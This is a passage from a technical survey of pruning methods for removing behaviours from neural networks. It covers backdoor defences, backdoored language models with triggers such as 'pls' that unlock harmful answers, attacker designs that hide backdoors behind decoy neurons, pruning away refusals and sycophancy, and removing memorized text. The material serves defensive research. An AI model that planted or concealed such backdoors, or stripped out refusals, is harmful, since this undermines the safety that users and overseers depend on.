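Pochinkov and Schoots apply a similar comparison to neurons. They wanted to know whether a model keeps different abilities in different parts, and a neuron is a more natural part than a single weight. They run the model on a "forget" dataset, such as computer code, and a "retain" dataset, such as general text. For each neuron they calculate

score = importance on forget data / (importance on retain data + ε),

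where ε is a small constant. Their usual measure of importance is the average absolute activation. They also tried the standard deviation, the root mean square and the share of inputs that produce a positive activation, but the average absolute activation worked most reliably.

Suppose one neuron has an average activation of 0.8 on code and 0.1 on general text, while another has 2.0 and 1.0. If ε is 0.01, the first neuron scores 7.3 and the second scores 2.0, so pruning removes the first neuron before the second, even though the second is more active on code. A third neuron with averages of 0.02 and 0.001 hardly responds to anything, but it would score 20 if ε were zero. With ε at 0.01, it scores only 1.8.

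Pochinkov and Schoots deleted a neuron in a feed-forward layer by setting its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights to zero. In their main experiments, they deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each round, because other parts of a model can take over the function of a deleted part. This worked slightly better than deleting the same number of neurons all at once.

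The neuron score needs only forward passes, with no gradients, so Pochinkov and Schoots could run their experiments on a single gaming graphics card. Larger incoming weights tend to produce larger activations on both datasets, so their effect mostly cancels in the ratio. The outgoing weights, which determine what the rest of the network receives, don't affect the score. The score also has no sign, so a neuron that helps the model write code can get the same score as one that hinders it.

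### Training the mask

Deletion Tuning, which Lu and colleagues introduced in November 2026, doesn't settle on a score in advance. It learns the mask through the same kind of training that normally adjusts the weights. It works on the gate projections, matrices that control how strongly signals pass through the feed-forward part of each layer. All the model's weights stay frozen, and each gate weight w gets an adjustable number G. During training, the model uses

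w × σ(αG), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

in place of w. The multiplier σ(αG) lies between 0 and 1, and α rises from 1,000 to 10,000 in the main experiments, which pushes the multiplier towards one end or the other. If G is 0.001, the multiplier is 0.73 at the start and 0.99995 at the end. After training, a weight keeps its original value if G is positive and becomes zero if G is negative.

The signed score reappears in this method because, by the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to G is w × g multiplied by a positive factor, which is largest when G is near zero. Training thus lowers G for the weights whose removal should reduce the loss. Unlike B-TAP, the method recalculates w × g at every step with the current mask in place, so earlier deletions influence later ones. Lu and colleagues also reverse B-TAP's aim by training on behaviour they want, so their method tends to delete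 weights that interfere with that behaviour.

Magnitude plays a secondary role. The starting values of G come from Wanda's score, which includes magnitude, and training on most tasks slightly favours keeping larger weights. To check whether this starting point explained the results, Lu and colleagues pruned with Wanda alone at eight sparsities. Even the best of these stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's accuracy.

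The learned masks did far better. In the experiments below, Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics, training either all the weights or only the mask. They tested the Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the Qwen models on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Original accuracy | All weights trained | Only the mask trained |
|---|---|---|---|
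| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.5% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.4% | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.7% | 44.4% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.4% | 54.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% |

Each mask deleted less than 0.05% of the model's weights. Deleting these weights matched full fine-tuning in the four models with at least seven billion weights, but fell somewhat short in the smaller models. It also matched full fine-tuning when Lu and colleagues trained a three-billion-weight model on fixed example answers and a seven-billion-weight model to use software tools.

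Pruning can add abilities as well as remove them, because removing the right weights can change how the remaining ones work together. Some of the improvement came from making the model more reliable at things it could already do. With a single attempt at each GSM8K problem, the original Llama-3-8B solved 53.2% and the pruned model solved 81.8%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the original solved 95.3% at least once and the pruned model solved 99.6%. The original 1B model's score of 1.2% is so low that the model may often have failed to give its answer in the required form, which would make its improvement look larger than it was.

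The masks had little effect on other abilities. Average accuracy on six unrelated tests stayed within one percentage point of the original for all three Llama models, whereas full fine-tuning reduced it by 1.3 to 3.1 points. The small number of altered weights doesn't explain this, because the models lost more of their other abilities when Lu and colleagues instead retrained a random 0.05% of the weights, about as many as the masks deleted.

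The deletions also fell on the weights that dominate each matrix less often than chance would predict. Lu and colleagues reduced each original matrix to its 128 strongest patterns and marked the larger half of the resulting entries. Random deletions would have fallen on marked positions 50% of the time, but only 43% to 46% of the actual deletions did. The share for full fine-tuning was similar, at 41% to 46%.

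Someone could use the same method to remove a behaviour by training the mask to make unwanted outputs less likely while preserving the rest, but Lu and colleagues did not try this. It would take more computing than B-TAP, which calculates its scores in one pass through a few hundred examples, because the mask needs a full training run and one extra number for every weight it covers. Their results also give testers a reason to check a pruned model for new behaviours as well as lost ones.

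### What the scores can miss

B-TAP estimates the effect of removing each weight with all the others in place. Suppose a signal of size 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 and then a weight of 0.4, so 0.2 comes out, and the loss falls by 1 for every unit that comes out. The gradients are −0.4 for the first weight and −0.5 for the second, and both weights score −0.2. Adding the scores predicts that removing both weights will raise the loss by 0.4. The true rise is 0.2, because removing either weight blocks the signal. When two weights can replace each other, the predicted rise is too small, because each may score close to zero while the other is in place.

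Gradients also shrink as a model becomes certain. If a model gives a memorized passage a probability of 0.9999, a slight change to any weight hardly affects the loss, so every score is close to zero. Removing an important weight could still stop the model from reproducing the passage. The order of the scores may remain useful, but their sizes greatly understate the effect of removing weights.

All these methods depend on the examples. Orgad and colleagues got substantially better results when they scored weights on plain text, without the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. They suspect that the markers cause the scoring to pick out weights that process the chat format and have nothing to do with harm. For preservation data, 412 examples worked better than 128, but using more than 412 did not help. With fewer than 50 harmful examples, pruning often damaged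 general abilities.

A dataset can also represent something slightly different from the behaviour the researcher has in mind. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether deleting "coding" neurons removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code. They can't tell which from their scores. They also note that no suitable dataset exists for many behaviours people might want to remove. Preservation data has a similar weakness, since it protects only the abilities that its examples use.

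Finally, a behaviour may not correspond to any particular set of weights. Orgad and colleagues compared two ways of pruning away refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One removed about 2,600 times as many weights as the other, and the two sets overlapped by only 0.02%, yet the pruned models behaved similarly. Weights whose removal stops a behaviour are therefore not necessarily the only such weights, or the best ones to remove.

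A behaviour can also depend on a pattern that runs through a whole matrix. Xu and colleagues trained one version of their household agent to predict the effects of its actions before training it to complete tasks. They later kept only the strongest pattern in each matrix's changes from the first stage and left the changes from the second stage intact. The success rate fell only from 84.4% to 78.7%. Such a pattern can involve a small change to every weight in the matrix, in which case pruning a few weights would leave most of it in place.

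In other cases, two behaviours depend on some of the same weights. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that pruning the weights behind sycophancy also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The weights that supported the two behaviours overlapped considerably. Adding examples of useful corrections to the preservation data would protect the shared weights but leave some of the sycophancy in place.

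## Removing backdoors

Backdoors were the first behaviours that researchers tried to remove by pruning, and they are still one of the clearest tests of the method. Researchers plant the backdoor themselves, so they know the trigger and the intended output, and they know that a clean network would not respond this way. They can then measure the attack success rate before and after pruning.

Someone defending a real system knows much less. They may have a network downloaded from a stranger and a few hundred clean examples (examples without a trigger). They don't know the trigger, or even whether there is one, so they can't calculate attribution scores on triggered inputs. Most backdoor defences therefore look for indirect signs that a neuron or filter serves a backdoor.

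### Quiet neurons

A network that learns a backdoor without losing accuracy must have had some spare capacity. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, looked for that capacity in neurons that barely activate on clean inputs. They recorded each neuron's average activation on clean examples, then removed neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active, and stopped once accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

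They tested this on three backdoors. In a face recognition network, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify anyone as one chosen person. In a speech network, a noise pattern made it report the next digit up from the one spoken. In a traffic sign detector, a sticky note made it mistake one kind of sign for another.

Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changed. The next ones responded mainly to the trigger, and attack success fell sharply while accuracy held up. This drop came only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. Further pruning reached neurons that the network needed for clean inputs. When pruning stopped, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

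Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat their own defence by putting the backdoor in neurons that the network also uses for clean inputs. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its quiet neurons and trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain. The attacker then restores the quiet neurons as decoys, lowering their biases so that they stay quiet. A defender who prunes the quietest neurons removes only decoys at first. In the face network, the attack kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, cutting attack success to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

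The full method, Fine-Pruning, prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean examples. Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, which fine-tuning alone would barely change because their gradients are close to zero. If the backdoor uses neurons that also process clean inputs, pruning leaves them in place, but fine-tuning changes them. The table gives attack success rates.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
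|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | With decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | With decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | With decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic sign attack is harder to stop because any wrong label on a triggered sign counts as a success.

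### Sensitive neurons

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found a way to activate backdoor neurons without the trigger. These neurons barely respond to clean images, but increasing their weights and bias can activate them. Wu and Wang scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited amount, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean images. Under the same limit, backdoored networks misclassified more images than clean networks did, and they assigned the attacker's target label to most of the images they misclassified.

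Adversarial Neuron Pruning gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its incoming weights. It then trains the masks to minimise

α L(m) + (1 − α) max L(m + δ),

where L is the loss on clean images and δ is the most damaging set of changes within the limit. The first term preserves accuracy. The second favours removing neurons that would cause errors if someone disturbed them. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and limited the changes to 40% of each neuron's original weights. They then pruned every neuron with a mask value below 0.2, which was about 5% of them.

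Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points. It did this by removing neurons alone, without fine-tuning. Fine-Pruning left an average attack success rate of 21.3% in the same tests. The tests used ResNet-18, an image network with 4,810 neurons by the paper's count, and 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes.

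A more thorough search for damaging changes did not always help. An attack that blends a noise pattern into the picture still succeeded 0.46% of the time after a one-step search, but 31.34% of the time after a ten-step search with the same limit. The longer search made too many ordinary neurons look suspicious, so the method could no longer pick out the ones that mattered to the backdoor.

### Filters that are larger than their normal work requires

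Magnitude pruning removes small weights because they usually matter less. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) uses this relationship between magnitude and importance to find backdoors, but mostly targets large filters.

They began with networks whose triggers they knew, and measured each filter's clean loss change and backdoor loss change. The clean loss change is how much the loss on clean images rises when the filter's weights are set to zero. The backdoor loss change is the same measurement on triggered images, with the attacker's label counted as correct. Some filters mattered only for clean images and some only for the backdoor. Filters they call hybrid mattered for both, and redundant filters mattered for neither.

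Weight decay tends to shrink weights that contribute little, so a filter's norm roughly reflects its total contribution, while the clean loss change reflects only its contribution on clean images. A filter that also serves a backdoor should therefore have a larger norm than its clean loss change would suggest. In the networks examined, most backdoor filters did have larger norms than clean filters with the same clean loss change. Here too, large weights carry more of what the network has learned, including the backdoor.

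A defender can measure norms and clean loss without knowing the trigger. Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning combines them in three objectives.

**Weight penalty.** Each filter j gets a mask value mⱼ between 0 and 1. Training minimises

L(m) + λ Σ nⱼmⱼ,

where L(m) is the clean loss of the masked network, nⱼ is the filter's norm and λ is a small constant. Suppose removing either of two filters would raise the clean loss by 0.001, and λ is 0.0005. If the first filter has a norm of 3, removing it saves a penalty of 0.0015, so training removes it. If the second has a norm of 1, removing it saves only 0.0005, so training keeps it. The two filters are equally useful on clean images, but the larger one is more likely to be doing something else as well.

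**Clean suppression.** The weight penalty alone was enough against some older attacks, but other attacks produce small backdoor filters that look redundant. The method therefore first damages a copy of the network on purpose, by training its weights θ to maximise

L(θ) − μ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and μ is another small constant. Shrinking a weight that clean images need both raises the loss and reduces the penalty, while shrinking a backdoor weight only reduces the penalty. Clean weights therefore shrink faster, and the backdoor filters become relatively large. The method then applies the weight penalty to this damaged copy.

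**Clean preserving.** Some hybrid filters are too important to lose. The method returns to the original network, gives each filter a second mask value between 1 and 2, and minimises

L(m) − λ Σ nⱼmⱼ.

Li and colleagues report that the values rise for filters that are critical to clean accuracy and hardly change for backdoor and redundant filters. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, since it rewards enlarging any large filter, including backdoor filters. It probably works because λ is so small that the clean loss mostly determines which values change.

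The method adds the two mask values for each filter and prunes the 30 filters with the lowest totals. For example, a backdoor filter might score 0 + 1 = 1, while a hybrid filter that the network needs might score 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 and be kept, along with its contribution to the backdoor.

Li and colleagues tested ten attacks on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, giving the defender 500 clean images. The last column is for their method.

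| Attack | Type | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Same trigger on every image | 25.31% | 1.12% | 0.47% |
| Trojan | Same trigger on every image | 62.57% | 1.31% | 0.92% |
| Blend | Same trigger on every image | 76.44% | 0.90% | 0.87% |
| CL | Clean-label | 36.42% | 5.47% | 0.62% |
| SIG | Clean-label | 23.56% | 5.39% | 1.32% |
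| IAB | Trigger varies by image | 38.95% | 1.52% | 0.48% |
| WaNet | Trigger varies by image | 69.74% | 8.89% | 3.64% |
| FC | Alters internal features | 98.04% | 77.42% | 1.87% |
| DFST | Alters internal features | 80.76% | 19.80% | 20.40% |
| LIRA | Adaptive | 90.52% | 21.25% | 9.72% |
| Average | | 60.23% | 14.31% | 4.03% |

Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 97% of the time. Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning was the best defence against nine of the ten attacks in this comparison. The exception was DFST, which still worked on a fifth of triggered images.

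The method also reduced accuracy less than the paper's averages suggest. The ten undefended networks had a mean clean accuracy of 92.94%, calculated from their individual results, and the pruned networks had 92.23%, a loss of 0.7 points. The paper reports a loss of 2.19 points because it gives the undefended average as 94.42%, which doesn't match the individual results.

Another printed average overstates the lead of Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning. Its closest rival, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, also damages the network's clean performance and then looks for the filters to remove while restoring it. The printed average attack success for this rival is 7.60%, but its rows average 5.77%. Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning still did slightly better.

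Results were similar for six attacks on a larger network trained on 12 ImageNet classes. Attack success averaged 4.50%, and mean accuracy fell from 89.64% to 88.68%.

The method was weaker when the attacker had poisoned fewer training images. With 5,000 poisoned images, it cut the BadNets attack's success rate to 0.47% with almost no loss of accuracy. With 250, the attack still succeeded 10.40% of the time, and accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The method did even worse against a version of the attack that moves every image to the next label, reducing its success rate only from 63.51% to 44.38% with 250 poisoned images. Li and colleagues suggest that backdoor neurons are harder to tell apart from clean ones when there are few poisoned examples.

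They also found that the link between norm and importance is less clear in networks trained with little weight decay, or stopped before training has settled. Clean suppression helps in these cases, but the method still depends on training to make magnitude informative. This is not guaranteed, because a ReLU neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output.

### Masks that work in both directions

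The methods described so far identify parts the network can do without. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition. If the right parts have been found, removing all the others instead should leave the backdoor working and destroy normal performance.

Their method learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each filter. The first, a, says whether the filter serves clean images or the backdoor. The second, s, says whether both pruned versions of the network should keep it. In simplified form, the two masks are

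mask = a + s(1 − a), and inverse mask = (1 − a) + sa.

If s is 1, both masks keep the filter. If s is 0 and a is 1, the mask keeps the filter and the inverse mask removes it. Most filters should have s close to 1, because each version needs a working network around its own specialised parts.

The defender has no triggered images, so the method makes substitutes:

1. Train the masks so that the mask preserves the network's answers on clean images and the inverse mask destroys them.
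2. Alter each clean image so that the full network changes its answer, and the inverse-masked network agrees with the new answer. The inverse-masked network has lost the parts it needs for normal work, so these alterations tend to exploit the backdoor.
3. Retrain the masks so that the masked network gives the original answers to the altered images, while keeping the earlier conditions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then use the mask to prune the network.

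Dunnett and colleagues tested this on 288 combinations of eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three poisoning rates. They gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. The table gives median results and includes FT-SAM, a strong defence that uses fine-tuning.

| Method | Attack success, 2 per class | Accuracy lost, 2 per class | Attack success, 100 per class | Accuracy lost, 100 per class |
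|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 29.5% | 3.2% | 12.4% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 51.4% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Invertible masks | 5.6% | 17.3% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| FT-SAM | 4.6% | 19.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Invertible masks removed far more of the backdoor than the older pruning methods, but they also reduced accuracy substantially. With 100 images per class, fine-tuning did better on both measures. When clean images were scarce, pruning was more competitive and also better at restoring the correct label to triggered images. A low attack success rate does not guarantee correct labels, since a network that no longer calls every stickered stop sign a speed limit sign might still call some of them warning signs.

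The method worked less consistently on vision transformers, which use the same general design as language models to process images. It cut the success rates of two attacks to below 10%, but a third attack, whose trigger changes from image to image, still succeeded about 70% of the time.

Fine-Pruning's results vary widely between papers. After Fine-Pruning, attacks still succeeded 60% of the time on average in the tests by Li and colleagues and 21% in those by Wu and Wang, against a median of 12% here. The tests used different attacks, networks and amounts of clean data. Researchers also have to choose how far to prune and how hard to fine-tune, so when a newer method does much better than Fine-Pruning in one paper, the gap may partly reflect how Fine-Pruning was set up.

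### Clean-label backdoors

A person checking the training data might notice if an attacker has given triggered examples a false label, such as "truck" for a picture of a dog. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. The network can still learn to treat the trigger as evidence for that class.

In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) planted clean-label backdoors in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate through pulses and respond to their timing. The data came from cameras that record each change in brightness as a separate event. The trigger changed the timing of the events, for example by squeezing them into a short burst, but not their location or number. On a dataset of handwritten digits, altering 59 training examples was enough for a 100% attack success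 rate.

They then removed the neurons that fired least on clean examples, as in the first stage of Fine-Pruning, until accuracy fell by four points. This left attack success unchanged in three of six networks. The largest drop was 28 points, with a standard error of 27, so even that could be due to chance.

Riaño and colleagues argue that neurons also used for normal inputs must have learned the trigger, because a clean-label attacker never changes the weights directly. This reason is weak, because an attacker who poisons data with false labels doesn't change them directly either. Pruning may have failed because the neurons were shared, but there could be other causes.

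How well pruning removes a backdoor can depend on the type of network. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains that spiking networks carry information in precise pulse timings, so they need nearly every neuron, and pruning lowers accuracy while barely reducing attack success. The result may also depend on the pruning method, because the researchers pruned only one layer and ranked its neurons solely by how often they fired.

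Pruning also works against clean-label attacks in ordinary image networks. Adversarial Neuron Pruning cut the success rates of two such attacks from 99.94% to 3.98% and from 94.26% to 0.28% in the original tests. Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning left success rates of 0.62% and 1.32%. Even Fine-Pruning did better on these attacks than on most others.

The spiking networks might also have responded to fine-tuning, the second stage of Fine-Pruning, which the experiment left out. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning helps when neurons are shared, as they are here, because clean examples activate those neurons and so change their weights. Riaño and colleagues, however, expected it to restore accuracy without removing the backdoor.

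### Backdoors in language models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In models with a refusal backdoor, a trigger such as "pls" makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In models with a sentiment backdoor, the trigger makes the model's answers to ordinary questions extremely negative.

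Researchers have used pruning to test whether backdoors are more concentrated than general abilities. They removed whole attention heads, whole feed-forward layers, the smallest weights across the model or in each layer, or random weights. None of these methods targets the backdoor, but if it occupies only a small part of the model, it should still tend to break before abilities that are spread across many parts.

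The table gives approximate averages at 50% sparsity. Before pruning, the models scored about 58% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

| Backdoor | What was removed | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Attention heads | 21% | 10% | 43–45% |
| Refusal | Feed-forward layers | 21% | 7% | 43–45% |
| Refusal | Single weights across the full model | 21% | 2% | 30% |
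| Sentiment | Heads or layers | 46% | 26% | 44% |

The single-weight row most likely shows the effect of global magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights wherever they are in the model.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that removing whole heads or layers weakens refusal backdoors faster than general ability. The gap is smaller after subtracting the score expected from guessing. The models began 33 points above chance on MMLU and kept 18 to 20 of those points, or 55% to 61%. Refusal backdoors kept about 48% of their attack success after heads were removed and 33% after layers were removed. By this measure, only removing layers clearly weakened refusal backdoors more than general ability. Sentiment backdoors kept about 57%, almost the same share as general ability.

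The success rate of a refusal backdoor may also fall partly because pruning has damaged the model's abilities, even if the backdoor remains. The classifier counts an answer only if it contains the harmful behaviour requested. A damaged model might still respond to the trigger by agreeing to help, then fail to write anything useful.

At 90% sparsity, attack success for sentiment backdoors rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to 24%, no better than guessing. Pruning evidently didn't break the backdoor before the rest of the model. Whether the backdoor became stronger is less clear, because the language model that judged the answers may have mistaken some broken text for negative text. Comparing the pruned models' answers with and without the trigger would show how much of the effect still depended on the trigger.

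Testing only the planted trigger can also make removal look more complete than it is. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to several phrases referring to Joe Biden, but it responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" as well, with attack success rates of up to 97%. A defender who removed the response to one name would need to check the others.

Pruning can work better with a more informative score. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compares several scores on language models when the defender has neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. Gradient-based pruning worked best against triggers made of a particular sentence structure, and it maintained accuracy on clean text.

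### When a backdoor is localized enough to prune

A backdoor is localized enough to prune if removing some set of the network's parts stops the trigger from working before it does much harm to anything else. The set can be large. Liu and colleagues removed more than two-thirds of the neurons in a layer of each of their networks, but most of those neurons were contributing very little.

How easily a backdoor can be pruned can differ between layers of the same network. Wu and Wang planted a backdoor in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Pruning two neurons in the second layer cut attack success to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%. Pruning 150 neurons in a later layer still left attack success at 4.42% and reduced accuracy to 92.48%. A defender who had searched only the later layer might have concluded that the backdoor was too spread out to prune.

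The effect of pruning also depends on whether the defender removes whole filters or single weights. In a hybrid filter, some weights may support the backdoor while others process clean images. Removing the whole filter damages both functions, while removing single weights might disable the backdoor and spare the rest. The defender then has to find the backdoor weights among millions, usually with only a few hundred clean examples.

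Some backdoors may not correspond to a separate set of weights at any scale. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) represents a language model's backdoor as a single direction in its activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons. This direction was correlated with the directions that control refusals, so removing it outright made the models less safe. NEEDLE instead edits the weights layer by layer to remove the backdoor direction while preserving the part that overlaps with refusal. Pruning can't make such a partial adjustment to a weight. Across two model families and six attacks, NEEDLE had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared, but it needs information about the trigger.

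Pruning has worked best on image classifiers when the attacker used many poisoned examples and did not plan for the defence. It is less reliable when there are few poisoned examples, when the attacker shapes the network's internal features, or when the backdoor relies on a general ability such as writing in a negative tone. A defender usually can't tell which case applies, because clean accuracy looks normal in all of them. Without the trigger, they also can't measure whether pruning lowers the attack success rate. Fine-tuning on clean data after pruning is therefore a sensible precaution against backdoors that share neurons with the processing of normal inputs, although further training can bring back some removed behaviours.

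## Removing memorized data, facts and skills

Someone defending against a backdoor usually doesn't know what to look for, but someone who wants a model to stop reciting a private letter has the letter and can measure which weights the model uses to recite it. Whether such weights can be pruned without harming anything else depends a great deal on the data, fact or skill being removed.

### Passages of text

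Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues compared 17 ways to stop a language model from reciting its training data word for word in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2024). Three change the original training, three use fine-tuning, and eleven remove neurons or weights from the trained model. They developed the methods on small models with planted passages, because it is hard to tell unwanted recitation from a famous quotation in real text. They then applied the faster methods to two Pythia models.

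The table gives the share of a set of known memorized passages that each model still recited, and its perplexity on other text.

| Method | What it removes | Recited, 2.8B model | Perplexity | Recited, 6.9B model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.5% | 21.98 | 89.3% | 19.46 |
| Act | Neurons, by activation | 8.9% | 27.90 | 7.1% | 25.53 |
| Greedy | Weights, by repeated gradient search | 4.4% | 32.35 | 1.4% | 34.57 |
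| Durable | Weights with the largest gradients | 6.9% | 35.49 | 6.1% | 33.06 |
| Subnet | Weights, by a trained mask | 9.9% | 30.08 | 3.2% | 29.41 |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights, by a trained mask that also protects other text | 9.1% | 23.02 | 6.5% | 22.73 |

Every method in the table removed most of the recitation, so they differ mainly in how much they damage the model. Subnet and BalancedSubnet both train a mask to find the weights responsible for the memorized passages, but BalancedSubnet adds a penalty for choosing weights the model needs for ordinary text. In the smaller model, they reduced recitation about equally, but perplexity rose by 37% with Subnet and 5% with BalancedSubnet. In the larger model, BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by 17% and took about four minutes, compared with ten hours for Greedy.

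Sakarvadia and colleagues found that removing individual weights reduced memorization more than removing neurons did. However, Act, which removes neurons, damaged the model less, as measured by perplexity, than any weight-level method in the table except BalancedSubnet. Targeting individual weights seems to have helped only when the method also protected the model's performance on other text.

Planted backdoors were harder to remove than planted noise. In a small language model trained on Wikipedia, BalancedSubnet stopped the backdoor completely but raised perplexity from 63.15 to 71.86. All the other neuron and weight removal methods left the backdoor working at least 93% of the time. Fine-tuning on corrected copies of the poisoned passages and the rest of the clean data also stopped it, and lowered perplexity to 57.91. Fine-tuning took about four times as long as BalancedSubnet, so the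 main advantage of pruning in this test was speed.

### Removing passages without a list of them

BalancedSubnet needs examples of the memorized text. A company may not have a complete list of what its model can recite, so it would help to find the relevant parts of the network without such a list.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses curvature to identify what to remove. The loss on one memorized passage rises steeply if the weights change in certain directions, where a direction is a pattern of changes to many weights at once. But each passage has its own steep directions, so these should look flat when curvature is averaged over many passages. If a direction has a curvature of 50 on one passage in 10,000 and zero on the others, its average curvature is only 0.005. A direction that every passage uses might have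 a curvature of 1 on each of them, for an average of 1.

To estimate the average curvature, they ran the model on about 20 million tokens and recorded the inputs to each weight matrix and the gradients at its outputs. From these they calculated the main patterns in the inputs, vⱼ, and in the gradients, uᵢ, each with a strength, μⱼ or λᵢ. The matrix W can then be written as

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ,

where each term is one component and Cᵢⱼ is its size. The estimated curvature of a component is λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and sets the other coefficients to zero.

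Suppose the two gradient patterns have strengths of 3 and 1, and the two input patterns have strengths of 4 and 1. The four components then have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first alone accounts for 60% of the total, so the edit removes the other three, however large their coefficients are. This is pruning in a different set of coordinates, so most of the original weights change but few become exactly zero.

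Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a seven-billion-weight model with public training data. They compared the result with BalancedSubnet and with a method that uses singular value decomposition to split a matrix into components, without looking at any data, and then drops the smallest. They tested recitation on web text from the same collection as BalancedSubnet's training passages, and on historical quotations, a new kind of text for all three methods.

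| Method | Web text recited, 7B model | Quotations recited, 7B | Perplexity, 7B | Quotations recited, 1B | Perplexity, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| Lowest curvature removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| Smallest components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 | 39.6% | 26.94 |

BalancedSubnet also worked on memorized web passages outside its training set, so it had found something that many such passages share. Much of its effect did not carry over to quotations, but the curvature edit worked far better on them. However, the quotation test counted only the last eight tokens, which are easier to reproduce than the 48 tokens required for web text.

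In the larger model, ranking components by size worked nearly as well as ranking them by curvature and gave slightly lower perplexity. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the smaller model. Both methods still need some labels, because Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. A stress test that altered positions in the prompts brought back some copying. The average stretch of exact text roughly doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens in the model edited by curvature and from 4.6 to 9.8 in the model edited with BalancedSubnet.

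The same kind of edit improved an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of its training pictures random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. After the edit, the share of these pictures given the false label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share given the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

### What disappears along with the passages

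The language model fared worse. The table shows how much of its original performance the 7B model kept after the curvature edit. Each range covers several tests of the same kind.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

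The damage to mathematics was surprisingly narrow. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score hardly changed.

Accuracy also fell more on some facts than on others. In one test, accuracy on the rarest kind of fact, the names of companies' chief executives, fell by 78%, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most. This fits the averaging argument, since few passages would involve the weights used to recall an obscure fact.

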